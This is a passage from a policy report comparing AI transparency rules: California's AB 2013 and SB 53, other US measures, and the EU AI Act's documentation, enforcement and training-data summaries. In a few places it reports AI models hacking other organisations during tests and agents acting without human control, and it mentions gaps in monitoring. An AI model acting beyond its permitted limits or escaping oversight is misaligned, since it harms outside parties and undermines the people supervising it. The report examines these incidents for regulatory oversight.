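A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, which SB 53 does not. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no 10²⁶ threshold, so it covers many more developers.

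xAI sued to block the law in federal court at the end of December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also objected on free-speech grounds that the state was forcing it to speak. In March 2026, the court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That decision left AB 2013 in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

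The trade-secret argument has some merit. Companies spend heavily on choosing and filtering data, and a precise list of sources could save a rival much of that work. The argument is weaker against disclosing a general description, which would reveal little about the choices that make a dataset valuable. SB 53 largely avoids this conflict because it requires no information about training data and allows redactions for trade secrets.

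AB 2013 would help only a little in assessing benchmark scores, even if xAI loses. A description of the training data might show that a developer had used a particular website or collection of problems, which would be a useful warning of contamination, but it would not show whether the data included the test questions.

### Other American rules

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these laws and California's all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois requirements as stronger than California's. Since companies release models nationally, the strictest state can in effect set the national standard, unless Congress overrides state laws. In March 2026,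 the White House recommended that Congress do so, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The White House has since turned to voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Auditors could do the checking that SB 53 lacks, but readers of a system card would benefit only if the companies published the auditors' findings.

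The Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Like California's suit, such an inquiry can test whether a company's public statements were true, but it begins long after customers have relied on them.

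In November, four nonprofit organisations took a similar route, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The groups are asking for a court order, not damages. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so a case like this is one of the few ways for outsiders to bring a company's safety practices before a judge.

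The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer and published the same month, gives a more hopeful account of SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report identifies several choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

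The statute fits the "trust" part of that description better than the "verify" part. State officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but the law gives them no power to inspect a company or test its models. The Carnegie group accepts that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate. One of the group's contributors has since moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI, so they may now influence how that happens.

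## The European Union's AI Act: reports to the regulator and summaries for the public

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document more about their models than California's SB 53 does, but to publish less of it. The public gets summaries, while most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, or to businesses that build products on the models.

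These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### What the Act requires

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The company must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give businesses that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk".

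That term refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training the model in the earlier example, with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, would take slightly fewer operations than SB 53's threshold but nine times the EU's.

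*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, also requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It does not require developers to publish any of the results. Under both articles, the authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

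### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves many details open, such as what counts as state of the art. In July 2025, the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, was vice-chair for the transparency chapter.

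That chapter comes with a standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers details including the model's architecture, training data, computation and energy use. The form marks who may see each item. Businesses that build on the model receive the items meant for them without asking, but the AI Office must request its items and state a legal basis and purpose. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form.

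Under the safety chapter, a company should also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time its model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

| Document | Who receives it | When | What the public must get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation form, regulators' items | AI Office | On request | Nothing |
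| Documentation form, items for businesses building on the model | Those businesses | Without a request | Nothing |
| Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | By EU market entry, with limited extensions | A summary, in some cases |
| Serious incident report | AI Office | Without undue delay | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | By EU market entry | The whole document |

The Model Report includes some of the evidence that was missing from the public cards discussed earlier. The company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reed and colleagues found no such conditions and no example questions in the three reports they examined.

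The Code also requires companies to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find qualified testers. It requires a public summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company has some room to argue that the public doesn't need one.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

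When the Commission first listed the signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so Meta can organise its evidence differently but must still provide it. Another advantage of signing is that the Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

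Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance, though. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three major providers that had signed the Code but released new models without the required summary of training content. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* likewise found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By July 2026, these three companies and Meta had each published at least one, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

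Earlier that month, Maynard had found no summaries from Anthropic or Mistral that used the official template. He attributed the gaps largely to timing, since developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The later deadline can't explain the missing summary for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026, if Anthropic had placed it on the EU market by then.

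### Grok 4.5's public summary

The European Commission published a template for these summaries, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The following answers come from the second version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6.

| Field | SpaceXAI's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5 |
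| Date placed on the EU market | August 12, 2026 |
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each |
| Languages | Many, with strong English coverage |
| Latest data | June 2026 |
| Large public datasets | None named; "publicly available sources from the Internet" |
| Commercially licensed data | Yes, text and images |
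| Other private data | Yes, no supplier named in this field |
| Web crawling | Yes, from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Types of site, with X the only named example |
| User data | Yes, subject to opt-outs |
| AI-generated data | Yes, from models including Grok 4.3 |
| Other sources | Yes, including material written by staff and tutors |
| Signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs from data mining | No, but SpaceXAI says it respects opt-out signals |
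| Illegal content | Filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

SpaceXAI did not offer Grok 4.5 in the EU when it launched the model elsewhere on July 8, and it is unclear when the model became available there. August 12 is the date for Grok 4.6, and the second version of the summary has no separate date for Grok 4.5. The model probably reached the EU in July or early August, because Maynard was discussing a summary for it in July and a summary is due by market entry, though SpaceXAI may have published the summary early.

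The EU's deadlines run from the day a model enters the EU market, so a company that launches elsewhere first gets more time to prepare its documents. In the meantime, Europeans can read the company's benchmark claims online.

The size bands are broad. For text, a company chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Of the 11 models that Maynard compared, six were in the top band and five in the middle.

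GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all chose the top band for text, images, audio and video, so the size fields don't distinguish them at all. SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters, is in the same band for text. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, training a model of that size on 11 trillion tokens would take

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

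That is about a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The questions about data sources are more useful, but mainly for distinguishing kinds of developer. Switzerland's Apertus model used only public datasets, and the image company Bria used only licensed material. Meta, OpenAI and xAI each answered yes for all six types of source that Maynard compared. Google answered only three of the six questions.

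The template requires companies to list the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of data, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, but SpaceXAI mostly gives categories of website, such as "government and institutional resources". The AI Office could easily query this answer. It can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, though it won't check individual works, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

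Some of the summary's vagueness is deliberate. *Recital 107*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, so that it helps copyright holders without exposing trade secrets. It wasn't meant for judging benchmark scores and is little help in doing so. The most useful field for that purpose is the data cut-off, June 2026, because test questions posted online before then could be in the training data. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether it searched for them. Assessing Grok 4.5's launch claims still requires the model card.

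### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, require measures to reduce risk, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and these powers as a fallback.

The maximum fine, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. These powers could speed up future evaluations. Before they took effect, the EU sought access to Anthropic's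 Mythos model for months, and the company agreed only in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint channel for businesses that build on a model and believe its developer has broken the rules, and another for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission first used its formal powers in the last week of August, when it sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and contacted developers that had not published the training-data form.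 The EU has thus started to pursue missing public documents, which California's Attorney General has not visibly done. The Commission's known uses of its new powers so far are all requests for information, and it has not announced a fine or a restriction on any model.

### The reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that by the end of July both companies had briefed the Commission on the incidents in which their models hacked other organisations during tests. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays an earlier press report.

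In a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings.

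The reported concern is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. It does not seem to involve a missing model card or training-data summary. Documentation matters indirectly, because the Commission needs the companies' records to decide whether they assessed the risks properly, and because an incomplete answer to a formal request is itself an offence.

Even that case is uncertain, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover either company's tests. The Commission could cite Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That argument would be strongest for a model that was already on sale when the company tested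 it, and harder to apply to the experimental models involved in OpenAI's incident.

### What confidentiality gains and costs

Companies can be more candid in a confidential report. OpenAI might have avoided the public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex if it had admitted the gaps in its monitoring only to the AI Office. But the AI Office can impose fines, so a company still has some reason to describe its weaknesses cautiously.

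The security argument is stronger, because the AI Office can study dangerous test material that no responsible company would publish.

This doesn't justify withholding ordinary test conditions, which rarely help an attacker. The Brussels think tank Bruegel considers the Code's transparency and safety chapters easy to comply with because developers already do most of what they require. Yet the Act gives readers of a launch announcement no right to any of these details, even if the AI Office has them.

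The public therefore depends on the AI Office to check companies' claims, but the office has limited capacity. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, three civil society groups and several researchers warned in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results.

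Articles 53 and 55 also don't require the AI Office to publish its conclusions. METR could at least publish its verdict on Anthropic's unredacted risk report. The AI Office could offer something similar at little risk by publishing the date it received each Model Report, the model version it covers, and the names of any outside evaluators.
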